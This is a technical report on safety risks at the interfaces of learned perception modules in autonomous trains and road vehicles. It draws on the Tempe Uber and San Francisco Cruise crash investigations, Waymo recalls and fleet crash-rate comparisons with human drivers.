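# Learned perception modules in autonomous trains and road vehicles: safety risks where the module meets the rest of the system

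## What a perception module does and what it is connected to

The perception module of an automated train or road vehicle turns sensor data into a description of the surrounding objects, including their positions and their classes, such as pedestrian, car or tree. It usually consists of one or more trained neural networks with conventional software around them. Other components use the description to choose a path, set a speed and apply the brakes.

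*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. The control side works with the perception module's output and has no access to the scene. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) models the perception module as a function h that produces an observation y = h(x, e) from the true state x and the environmental conditions e, and the controller as a function g that computes the steering or braking command u = g(y). In a lane-keeping car, x includes the true distance from the centre of the lane, and y includes the distance that a network estimates from the camera image. If the estimate is half a metre out, a fault-free controller will hold the car half a metre from the centre.

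A misperception is an output that differs from the true state of the scene, and it can occur even when every part is working. Czarnecki and Salay distinguish the crash risk caused by inadequate behaviour from the risks caused by malfunctions and security gaps. At dusk, for instance, a camera may deliver too little contrast for the network to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at the distance needed for braking. Here the design has reached a limit, which engineers call a functional insufficiency if it can lead to harm. It often becomes apparent only at an interface, which is any point where the module exchanges data, timing or assumptions with another component, a person or the environment.

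### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

When a pedestrian steps onto the road ahead of a driverless car, the camera records an image, and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. A detector, normally a neural network, searches each image or point cloud and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Software then discards the boxes that score below a threshold set by the developers. A fusion stage merges the remaining boxes from all sensors into one list. Fusion can compensate for a sensor that misses the pedestrian. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how sensor attacks spread through automated vehicles, gives an example in which an object is missing from the fused list only if the camera and lidar both miss it.

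A single camera image shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving. The tracker calculates its speed by linking detections of it across successive frames into a history of positions. A prediction stage extrapolates that history over the next few seconds, and the planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted positions. The brake controller then converts the chosen speed into brake pressure.

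Engineers like this chain of separate stages because they can upgrade one stage alone and trace an error to its origin. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes merging several of the stages into one network, identifies two drawbacks. Errors accumulate from stage to stage, and the interfaces pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, so later stages don't receive anything else the detector computed about the pedestrian.

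Some perception errors never affect braking. According to *SoK*, an upstream error can disturb planning only if it changes a quantity that the planner uses: the existence, position or class of an obstacle, the lane geometry, the state of a traffic signal, a predicted trajectory, the vehicle's own position or its route. Filtering over time can also absorb an error, as when a tracker keeps track of a pedestrian through one frame without a detection. However, a tracker that requires several detections before it confirms an object will take longer to confirm a real pedestrian.

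The system also uses a map, which supplies lanes, signals and speed limits once a localisation component has located the vehicle. A conventional safety system, such as automatic emergency braking in a car or train protection on a railway, can override the planner's command. A human may supervise from the driver's seat or from a remote workplace.

### Automation levels and safety terms

How much the system depends on the perception module varies with the human's role. Road engineers use the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the system drives, and the driver must take over on request. A level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it can operate, for example motorways in daylight without snow. Level 5 has no such restriction.

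*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes the grades of automation (GoA) used for railways. At GoA1, a driver runs the train by hand. At GoA2, the train accelerates and brakes automatically while a driver remains in charge. GoA3 has staff aboard but no driver, and GoA4 has no staff aboard. A train can run at a high grade without a learned perception module. Fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*), but they depend on special equipment along the track. An autonomous train has to run on existing lines and, where necessary, read the lineside signals.

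Engineers specify how dependable a function must be in several ways. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a class from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. A tolerable hazard rate is the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous state, usually per hour, and suits a function that runs continuously. For a function that a train needs only occasionally, engineers may prefer the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. Zeller's project, safe.trAIn, chose that measure for obstacle detection on German regional trains because they rarely meet obstacles, and set a target of about 1%. The developer then draws up a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

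### The on-board system of a driverless train

A modern European train may already carry an automatic safeguard, the European Train Control System (ETCS). Equipment along the line gives the train permission to run as far as a certain point, the End of Authority. The on-board computer calculates the train's stopping distance several times per second and commands the emergency brake if the train comes too close to that point, whatever the driver does. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares this function to a parachute. ETCS relies on signalling data, which does not show obstacles such as fallen trees, so up to Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2) the driver watches for them.

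*Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), a project document from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes an architecture for GoA3 and GoA4 with four main on-board modules. The perception module replaces the driver's vision. An automatic processing module selects the reaction to an incident, an automatic driving module controls the train's movement, and a repository holds data for the other modules. Both grades need much the same perception module, since neither has a driver. Zeller also lists a digital map, a trackside module for incidents, and a remote control centre with its counterpart on the train among the additions.

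If the perception module detects a person on the rails, the processing module predicts the point of collision and sends ETCS an "obstacle End of Authority" short of it. ETCS treats this End of Authority like any other limit of the train's permission to move, and brakes. For an animal, the processing module first sounds the horn, and what happens next depends on the animal's size. If the module predicts that a collision would have no serious consequences, the train may continue below 50 km/h, where the railway operator allows this.

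The tolerable hazard rate for on-board ETCS is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. The European Railway Agency stresses that this rate covers only failures to command the brakes when the information given to ETCS calls for braking. It does not cover an upstream perception module's failure to detect a person.

On lines without ETCS, the rest of the system depends even more on the perception module, which reads the lineside signal. A converter then translates the reading into an ETCS-compatible permission to proceed. Multiple signals often stand close together, so the module must also identify the one that applies to its own track. If it reads the neighbouring track's green light instead, the converter will issue a correctly formatted but wrong permission, and the protection system, which normally works independently of the train's vision, will supervise the run based on that error.

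### Differences between trains and cars

A car can steer around an obstacle, but a train can only brake or sound its horn. Because the rails fix the train's path, the perception module can concentrate on a narrow corridor, but it must identify the right one. Europe's Rail lists choosing the wrong track at a switch as an unsuccessful outcome. This error can lead to a collision or a needless stop, even if the detector has found every object in view.

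Trains and road vehicles differ most in their brakes. Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. Stopping distance is roughly d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take full effect and a the deceleration. For cars, UN Regulation No 13-H requires a deceleration of at least 5.76 m/s² in a test from 160 km/h with the engine connected, and a stopping distance of at most 0.1v + 0.0067v² metres, with v in km/h. In a worked example from the European Railway Agency, the brakes of a three-coach passenger train at the same speed take 3.5 s to build up, and one stretch of 760 m in the calculation corresponds to a deceleration of about 1.3 m/s².

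| From 160 km/h | Car, legal minimum | Passenger train, nominal emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 5.76 m/s² | about 1.3 m/s² |
| Distance before full braking | 16 m | 156 m |
| Distance under full braking | 172 m | 760 m |
| Total | 188 m | 916 m |

The train needs almost five times the distance, and the 916 m figure assumes favourable conditions. For this train on a slight downhill slope, ETCS calculates 2,107 m, because it allows for wet rails, weak brakes, inaccurate speed measurement and a driver reaction time of 13 s. Without the reaction time, the distance is about 1,530 m. By a similar calculation, a 600 m long freight train needs 2,189 m to stop from only 100 km/h, compared with 70 m for a car that just passes its braking test.

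Detection range matters more for the train than for the car. An object half a metre wide appears about a fifth as wide at the train's stopping distance of 916 m as at the car's 188 m, so the train's detector has far fewer pixels to work with when braking must begin. Delay matters more for the car, because both vehicles travel 44 m in one second at 160 km/h, which is nearly a quarter of the car's stopping distance but only a twentieth of the train's.

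### What can go wrong at each interface

**Input quality.** A network's measured error rate applies to the kind of input its developers tested it on. Boucault and colleagues list changes that can lower accuracy after a train enters service: an ageing sensor, a replacement with a different sensitivity, or a new tint in the windscreen in front of the camera. The railway can also change, for instance when signal lights get a new housing. Czarnecki and Salay add that a sensor's alignment or calibration may differ from that in training. A sensor may pass its self-test in all these cases. Fog, a drop of water on the lens or a train on the next track can also shorten the view, so Europe's Rail requires the on-board system to measure the remaining visibility.

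Boucault and colleagues imagine a module that classifies what lies ahead of a train as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for a human, animal, tree or rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke. Mistaking a rock for a tree therefore doesn't change how the train responds, while mistaking a person for smoke makes it speed up towards that person. An overall accuracy score counts both errors equally. The example supports Boucault and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can assess the learned component without taking the whole system into account.

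An object's class also depends on context. Europe's Rail calls a car waiting at a closed level crossing just an object, but calls the same car an obstacle if it is on the rails. There is no generally accepted definition of an obstacle; the project's working definition is an object that covers about 50 by 50 cm on the train's own track. An algorithm may mistake a crouching person for an animal or a thing, and the project suggests reacting cautiously by default to anything above a certain size. On the road, a tracker can lose an object's history when the object's class changes between frames, which contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

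An empty list of objects can mean either that the track is clear or that the module could not see beyond the next bend. Confidence scores can also be misread, since a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the network is right nine times in ten. If the module passes on only its best estimate, for example that a pedestrian is walking away, the planner receives no information about the possibility that the pedestrian is standing still.

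**Timing.** Boucault and colleagues count an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be used. Suppose a detector delivers ten lists of objects per second and the tracker confirms an object after three matching detections. Confirmation then comes at least 0.2 s after the first detection, in which time a vehicle at 160 km/h travels 9 m. Each later stage adds delay. If the planner treats a position from 0.3 s ago as current, then at that speed a stationary obstacle ahead is 13 m closer than the planner calculates.

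**Assumptions about error patterns.** Control engineers often replace the whole perception process with a perception error model, which *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes as PEM(W) = W + ε, where W is the true world and ε is the error. That paper allows ε to include random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, while *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) concentrates on missed detections and noise. A controller that handles one error pattern may fail under another with the same average. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is one in 100,000. However, low sun or an unusual posture persists from frame to frame and may cause all five misses together.

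How much a given rate of perception failure reduces safety also depends on where and how fast the car is driving. In the intersection model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a one-in-a-thousand probability of perception failure reduces safety more on the open road than at an intersection when the car drives fast, but more at an intersection when it drives slowly. A specification that gives only a single failure rate does not show this difference.

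**Handover to a human or a fallback.** A person can correct a wrong output only with enough time and the right tools. Boucault and colleagues point out that a team of specialists can examine an output when time allows, but an operator under time pressure has only their own skill and the tools within reach. The operator can check a false alarm but gets no alarm when the module misses an obstacle. Technical fallbacks also depend on a signal. In the Europe's Rail design, a train that can identify its own track only a short way ahead slows down, but only if the system has detected that its view is short.

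**Replacing the model after retraining.** Zeller describes a development pipeline that stores the data behind bad predictions, trains a new model and publishes it as a package ready for installation. Even if the new network has a better average score and the same output format, it may make different errors from the old one. Its confidence scores may be higher, so the old threshold lets through more false objects, or it may miss an object for longer than the tracker can bridge. Engineers who tuned the threshold and the tracker to the old network have to check both again. Boucault and colleagues ask whether freezing learning before a train enters service is necessary and sufficient. One reason is that, after an accident, investigators must be able to run the module as it was at the time on a recording of the same input data.

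## Accident investigations and recalls

The records of two automated-car crashes in the United States are detailed enough to trace an error from the sensors to the brakes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. In both cases the sensors registered the person before the impact, and investigators reported no sensor or computer failure that could explain what followed.

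### Tempe, 18 March 2018

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a converted Volvo XC90, had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. At 9:58 pm it was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

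Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
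|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | No path; object not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
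| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 s | – | Operator takes the steering wheel at 63 km/h |

The perception module itself misclassified the woman and never labelled her a pedestrian, but its position data were much better. Radar and then lidar had located her for more than five seconds, and a tracker that simply joined those positions would have shown an object moving towards the car's lane. The software discarded the positions because the label had changed. The labelling error need not have mattered, but it became dangerous at the interface between classification and path prediction.

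Keeping the history would not have been enough. At 3.9 s and again at 2.5 s, the software had kept the same classification for two consecutive readings, so it had a short history to use. It still predicted movement along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and could measure their speed.

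Uber knew that pedestrians might cross between junctions. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and Uber had trained operators for these encounters. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a limitation it should have anticipated.

**Braking.** The software recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber introduced this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause also delayed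 the car's response to real hazards.

The operator received no alert when the pause began. After the one-second pause, the software would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact speed.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. If the software had braked immediately but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. With immediate braking and the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been around 35 km/h. The slow build-up therefore mattered as well as the pause, but both mattered less than the four seconds in which the software had predicted that the object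 would stay out of the car's path.

The Volvo came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could also react to pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two simultaneous braking commands. Both problems arose from having two systems share a vehicle, not from the quality of either system's perception.

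Volvo later simulated how its own system would have reacted, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Emergency braking started 1.4 s before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo's system reacted only 0.2 s before the point at which Uber's had recognized the emergency, but it used the remaining time to brake.

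The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was designed to work. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, supports the result without relying on simulated sensors. In the test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

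The operator in the driver's seat, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her final glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

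The Board also regarded prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Research it cited found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This undermines the assumption behind Uber's design, because the pause in braking made the system most dependent on the operator in the rare events for which she was least prepared. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing camera.

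The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The Board mentioned perception errors explicitly only in its separate findings, where it treated them as normal for a system under development and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against them.

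Before resuming tests in December 2018, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, this version classified the woman correctly when she was 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay is good evidence that the changes address the Tempe sequence but weak evidence about other sequences, because Uber knew this one when it made the changes.

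### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The public account of the second crash comes from two reports commissioned on the company's side, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. One is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The other is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At 9:29 pm, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. A pedestrian had walked onto the far crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

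| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 s | Last correct classification |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | Impact at 30 km/h |
| +0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
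| +1.78 s | First stop, for less than 0.1 s |
| +1.83 s | The car moves off again |
| +5.8 s | A discrepancy in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | Final stop, about 6 m further on |

The perception module worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It first detected her 38 s before the Cruise car reached her, and it classified and tracked both her and the Nissan correctly. The weakness was in the planner, which used those tracks to check whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path, but did not consider that they might collide with each other, even though their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision.

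The autonomous car's classification and tracking of the woman became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, while she was being carried on the Nissan's hood and roof. The autonomous car eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although it was not accurately tracking a person.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 s before contact to avoid it. That deadline fell about 2.1 s after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, so a planner that braked in response to a collision in the next lane might have had enough time. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided the contact even if it had reacted to the first collision, and the published calculation does not fully explain why.

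Exponent also considered it unlikely that a reasonable human driver could have avoided the contact. It estimated that a driver would need 2.0 to 3.0 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 s to brake. Even the fastest combination, 3.1 s, is 0.2 s longer than the time available. The Cruise car compares much less favourably with a human driver after the impact. Exponent found that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

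Cruise's collision detection system estimated where an object had struck the car and how severe the collision was, then selected a response. It estimated the location from the object's track immediately before the impact. At that point the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and the software registered a side impact.

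The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane and clear the traffic after a side impact. It pulled over at up to 12 km/h with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even for a side impact. However, the lane edge was mislabeled in the car's map, and the software did not classify the position as a permitted stopping place.

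The dragging was caused by an inaccurate position, which a second component accepted as the location of the impact. The class label, which had been decisive in Tempe, made no difference to the pullover here because the collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user. A perception test that scored only classification would have missed the position error.

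A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and no component recognised that a person was under the car. The car finally stopped because a monitor for vehicle faults treated a difference between one rear wheel's rotation and that of the others as a malfunction.

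The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was already examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 because its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. The recall concerned this response, whether or not the first contact was avoidable.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall can be a software update, and the manufacturer describes the defect in a filing to NHTSA. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several since 2024. The filings are much less detailed than the two crash investigations, so this report can classify some of the faults only tentatively.

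| Recall | What the cars did | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Between perceived orientation and predicted motion |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | In the planner's assessment of the object, and in the map |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Detection or planning |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Interpretation of the bus's signals or planning |
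| May 2026 | Drove into standing water | After detection |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Detection, map or planning |

In the towing case, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck, which was facing backwards behind a tow truck. Waymo said the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because its orientation did not match the tow truck's. In the utility pole case, the map lacked a hard edge at the side of the alley, and the software had assigned too low a value to the damage a collision would cause. A planner that gives too little weight to that damage can fail to avoid a pole even when the detector reports it correctly.

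A detector may miss gates and chains because they are thin and some hang in the air. A planner may also treat a detected chain as something the car can drive through. Either error would lead to the same collision, so the recall category alone does not distinguish them.

The school bus recall raises a similar difficulty. US drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for such a bus. Waymo said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

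In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo limited the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 until the update of 5 November. It added that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for detecting people had remained fully functional. That statement concerns the risk to a child who steps out from behind the bus, but does not establish whether the cars misidentified the stop signals or identified them correctly and proceeded anyway. The narrow range of software versions suggests that an update introduced or exposed the fault. The NTSB has opened an investigation.

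The wording of the filing allows a firmer classification of the flooded-road case. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered an impassable flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to the filing, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The car had therefore detected the water but reacted too weakly. Perception may still have contributed if the software misjudged the depth. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the affected systems as those in use before "operational changes" on the day of the incident.

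According to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026) of the June 2026 recall, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. A missed barrier, an outdated map or a planner that gave too little weight to a detected closure could each cause this.

The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, the flood recall 3,791 and the construction zone recall 3,871. These figures count every vehicle with the affected software, including those that had never met a school bus or a flooded road, so they indicate little about how often each fault occurs. They do show how many vehicles could make the same error in the same situation, because all the vehicles in a recall had the same software.

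### Tesla's cameras and the Cambrian line

A system that depends on a human supervisor needs to detect when its view is poor. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the driver assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which requires constant driver supervision. The inquiry followed four crashes in reduced visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency is asking, among other things, whether the system detects that its cameras are degraded and warns the driver.

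Detecting that a camera has lost contrast and warning the driver are separate functions. The software can miss the loss of contrast, or it can notice and warn the driver too late. The opening of an inquiry does not establish that either failure occurred. The Tempe investigation shows why the warning matters, since the operator heard an alarm only 0.2 s before impact. The NTSB had also found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two earlier crashes of cars with level 2 systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

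A railway incident in Wales shows that a misleading output can defeat human supervision even in a system without machine learning. On the Cambrian Coast line, ETCS sends speed limits to the train. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran there without receiving the temporary speed restrictions. No accident resulted, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough warning.

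The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a signalling computer had restarted the evening before and had not loaded the restrictions for transmission. The signallers' screen still showed them as loaded, so the signallers could not have found the error by checking the screen. The system's designer had intended this check to be an independent safeguard, but a single software failure could affect both the transmission and the display.

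The equipment on the trains had no restriction to enforce because the system that should have supplied one had failed. Similarly, if a perception module missed an obstacle, the equipment relying on it would have nothing to act on.

### Selection, missing denominators and company data

Investigators usually examine a case because somebody was hurt or complained, so the same errors rarely get a public report when they do no harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the Uber car. None of the 37 involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian, so reviewing them would have given little hint of the combination of errors that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

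Treating the Tempe sequence as typical would be a mistake. The fleet made 50,000 trips along the route, but the NTSB does not state on how many of them the software changed a pedestrian's class or discarded tracking history it needed. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how often the fault occurred or what share of occurrences led to danger. Fleet crash rates can provide some of the missing context, but they leave out harmless misperceptions.

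People can disagree about the causes of even a well-documented crash. Exponent considered it impossible to assign a single root cause to the San Francisco crash as a whole. In Tempe, a correct path prediction, active Volvo brakes or an attentive operator might each have prevented the death. Investigators cannot tell from one crash which of these safeguards would prevent the most deaths across a fleet.

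Investigators also depend on the companies for much of their evidence. In Tempe, Uber supplied its software's classifications and predicted paths, and the NTSB lists Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the automation. The Board could check speeds and other vehicle movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but these didn't record what Uber's software had perceived. Involving the companies gives investigators access to people who understand the system, but it doesn't replace independent evidence.

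The San Francisco investigation depended more on the company's own material. Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its recordings, but it used data and a visualisation tool from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that Cruise's material was accurate or complete. It did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and Cruise's wider safety culture was outside its task. The public version of its report also omits technical passages to protect business information.

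Later analyses share these limits. Koopman (2024), a detailed examination of the crash and its aftermath, relies on the reports that Cruise commissioned. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless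 permit on 24 October.

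## Fleet records, train trials and interviews with engineers

Fleet crash rates show how often vehicles crash for the distance they drive, which investigations of single crashes cannot show. US companies must report their automated cars' crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, but they don't have to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any other company.

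### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) traveled without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
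| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the last column are rough estimates based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, with the human rate taken as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human rate. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

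The human crash rates come from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Police records miss many minor injuries, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

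Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. Dividing human crashes by human miles instead would cut the human rate by almost half and make a driverless fleet look much worse by comparison.

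The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has since published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which counted only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

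The two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's mileage and Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer among its research partners. IIHS also judged which crashes were serious enough to count, and kept 22% of the 736 that all companies had reported on public roads with the automation engaged. But only a large error in those judgements would remove a 68% difference.

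Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone, and too few freeway miles to include freeways. These rates therefore leave out the kind of driving involved in the June 2026 recall, which concerned closed freeway construction zones. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Car age seems to make little difference. In a 25-million-mile insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven cars and 90% below those for the newest ones.

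### What the total hides

The figures for each crash type compare Waymo's reported injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, and show where Waymo's advantage is largest.

| Crash type | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
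| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Another car may hit a Waymo car from behind because the other driver was inattentive, because the Waymo car's detector reported an obstacle that was not there, or because its planner braked too hard for a real one. The crash counts do not separate these causes, which would need different fixes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. However, a crash type's share can rise while its risk per mile falls. Front-to-rear crashes make up a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile.

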